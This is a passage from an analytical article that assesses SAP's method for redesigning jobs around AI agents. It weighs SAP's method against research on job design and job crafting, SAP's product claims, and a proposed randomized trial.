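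Hackman and Oldham tested the theory on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations, and the results broadly supported it. Later research has supported the five characteristics more than the formula. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies and found that adding the scores worked at least as well as multiplying them. The gap between 36 and 150 is therefore only a rough guide.

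The largest body of evidence is in *Integrating Motivational, Social, and Contextual Work Design Features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 259 studies of 219,625 people in total. These and similar characteristics accounted for 34% of the differences between people in job satisfaction and 25% of the differences in performance ratings, but only 2% of the differences in thoughts of leaving.

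Many such studies ask the same employees to describe both their job and their feelings about it, and contented employees may describe an ordinary job too favorably. All the studies also predate generative AI. They give employers good reason to care about job design, but they don't show that SAP's method produces good designs.

SAP's newest report recommends six changes in how organisations design work and links them to characteristics like these. The changes include preferring generalists to specialists and judging roles by impact instead of output, according to Fore. A clerk who became a generalist would probably gain variety but might lose the satisfaction of finishing one kind of work well.

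### Employees who redesign their own jobs

Another theory describes the employees who worry SAP much more favorably. In *Crafting a Job* (2001), Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton argued that employees constantly reshape their own work, often without asking anyone, which they called job crafting. People may change their tasks, their relationships at work or how they think about the job. Some hospital cleaners, for instance, saw themselves as helping to heal patients. They talked to patients and visitors and timed their work to help the nurses, while other cleaners with the same job did only what it required.

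A clerk who hands invoice matching to an AI agent and spends the morning talking to suppliers is job crafting. SAP would call this "drifting" if nobody had directed the change. Wrzesniewski and Dutton would see it as a possible source of meaning, though they did not assume that job crafting always benefits the employer.

Employees who craft their jobs tend to be more engaged. *Job Crafting: A Meta-Analysis* (Rudolph, Katz and colleagues, 2017) combined 122 samples with 35,670 workers and found a correlation of 0.45 between crafting and engagement. If both follow a bell curve, someone who crafts more than about 84% of colleagues would be expected to be more engaged than about 67% of them. Part of the link may exist because engaged people have more energy to improve their jobs.

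The kind of job crafting matters too. *A Meta-Analysis on Promotion- and Prevention-Focused Job Crafting* (Lichtenthaler and Fischbach, 2019) found more engagement and less burnout among people who sought out new challenges and support, and the opposite among people who mainly tried to avoid demands. A clerk might use an agent to make time for difficult disputes, or have a chatbot answer difficult suppliers to avoid dealing with them. Both would count as self-directed in SAP's survey.

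SAP could reply that this research measured how employees felt, not whether they worked safely. An enthusiastic clerk can still paste suppliers' bank details into a free chatbot. SAP could also point out that an employer that relies on job crafting alone will mostly help those who would have managed anyway. In the meta-analysis by Rudolph and colleagues, crafting correlated even more strongly, at 0.54, with a proactive personality, meaning a tendency to take the initiative.

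Both replies are reasonable, but they are better arguments for rules and training than for redesigning every job from above. The wholesale firm could forbid staff to put bank details into chatbots, require approval for large payments, train everyone, and let the clerks arrange the rest of their work themselves.

SAP's own executives sometimes recommend something similar. In SAP's paid article in Fortune, Krauss saw value in letting employees try out AI tools and find new uses for them. Krizanovic (2026), in *El mejor consejo para que la IA no automatice tu trabajo*, reports that Rebecca Carr, who leads SAP's HR products, advises workers to apply AI to their own tasks, with support and practical training from their employers. The blog post's alarm about self-directed change is hard to reconcile with this advice, unless the problem is a lack of support rather than direction.

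### Do the dimensions fit the AI of 2026?

Ordinary software has followed rules quickly for decades, but current AI models can also handle ambiguous requests and messy text. Planning and writing software, for example, requires constant judgment about what users need, yet Human Resources Director quotes Klein as expecting that AI might do all of SAP's software development within a few years.

SAP's products also do work that would partly stay with people under its dimensions. At Nestlé, an SAP assistant can decide which unpaid customer bills to pursue first, based on risk and business context, and recommend what to do next. SAP says another assistant has cut the effort of classifying goods for international trade by up to 50% in early use. Both tasks have rules, but difficult cases need interpretation.

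For reading and summarising, data quality matters less than it used to, because AI models can interpret emails and scanned letters that nobody has labelled. But it still matters when facts are missing. If nobody recorded that a pallet arrived damaged, neither the clerk nor an agent can work that out from the invoice. Industriemagazin's *SAP setzt auf 300 KI-Agenten* lists patchy data among the main obstacles for industrial firms that want to automate whole processes.

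The speed dimension is also dated. It gives people the advantage when there is time to reflect, but many AI models now give better answers too when they spend longer on a problem. People still have an advantage when they can use the extra time to ask a colleague or visit the warehouse.

SAP's evidence on emotional sensitivity is contradictory. The blog post assigns difficult performance conversations to people, but in the paid Fortune article, Krauss reported that 59% of employees would prefer an AI agent to their current manager and suggested that AI could take over performance coaching. The 59% may reflect dislike of those managers more than a liking for AI.

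An experiment helps explain why both could be true. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024) that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. So people may prefer a human even when AI writes the better reply.

Better AI changes the risk dimension least, because someone has to answer for a bad decision. But being responsible for a decision doesn't make a person good at making it. If an AI agent detects fraud better than the clerk, requiring the clerk to approve every payment could make payments easier to explain but no safer.

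SAP acknowledges that AI's strengths are constantly changing, so employers would have to keep reassessing jobs. As AI improves, assigning tasks by judgment, data quality and speed will leave fewer of them to people, so a symbiotic strategist who relied on these criteria would end up with much the same jobs as a maximalist. To avoid that, an employer would have to keep some tasks for people because they make the job worth doing, but none of the six dimensions covers whether a task does that.

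### Trials of the method

SAP's researchers developed their six-step model through interviews and working sessions with experts, and are now testing it with organisations on real jobs. The blog post doesn't name the organisations or give any results. The experts' views are a sensible starting point, but they can't show whether employees do better under the model.

The lab's other studies with customers would not fill this gap. SAP says they examine the effects of AI tools for HR, but a tool could be useful even in a badly designed job. SAP also plans to work with selected customers to measure how decisions about staff affect business results. Sundaresan presents this partly as a way to prove the value of SAP's products.

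A convincing trial would give the same AI tools, rules and training to, say, 60 accounts teams. SAP would redesign the jobs in 20 randomly chosen teams, let 20 others redesign their own with time set aside for it, and leave the jobs in the last 20 unchanged. After a year, it could compare errors, unsafe use of data, workload and engagement. If the teams that redesigned their own jobs did as well as those SAP redesigned, employers would have little reason to pay for SAP's method.

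### The "Autonomous Enterprise"

While the lab develops its method, SAP is selling products under the name "Autonomous Enterprise". SAP (2026) describes a company in which AI coordinates work across departments while people control the critical decisions. According to Taylor, SAP introduced the idea in May 2026 and in October began offering all customers Joule Work, a new way to use its software in ordinary language. The other parts of Autonomous Enterprise are a set of business programs with built-in assistants and a platform for building and supervising AI (SAP, 2026).

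SAP summarises the division of labour in HR as "People direct. Assistants orchestrate. Agents execute." Cooper notes SAP's emphasis on controls and on records that let a company trace what an agent did, which fits the risk dimension well. But SAP divides work by authority, with people giving instructions and AI carrying them out. Under the six dimensions, a person might have plenty of work to carry out, such as calling a supplier about damaged goods.

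Customers choose how much autonomy SAP's assistants have. Someone at the wholesale firm might let an agent pay any invoice under €5,000 without approval. That setting would change the clerk's job as much as a formal redesign would, but the person who chose it might work in IT and never have spoken to the clerk. SAP's method would be most useful if companies had to use it before changing such settings.

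SAP's marketing is less consistent. SAP executive Sundaresan writes on IT-Online that intelligent systems will take on the operational burden while people do "the work that only they can do". This comes close to the maximalist idea that people get the tasks AI can't do, though the article presents it as human progress. Sundaresan also puts automating HR first, as the "foundation", and redesigning work second. A symbiotic strategist would decide who should do a task before automating it.

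SAP mostly advertises efficiency results. It reports that Joule Work is available to its 110,000 employees and has raised productivity by 20% across finance, HR and procurement. Such gains may be valuable, but a maximalist would also judge success by efficiency. To show that its products support the other approach, SAP would also have to report how employees' autonomy, engagement and variety of work changed.
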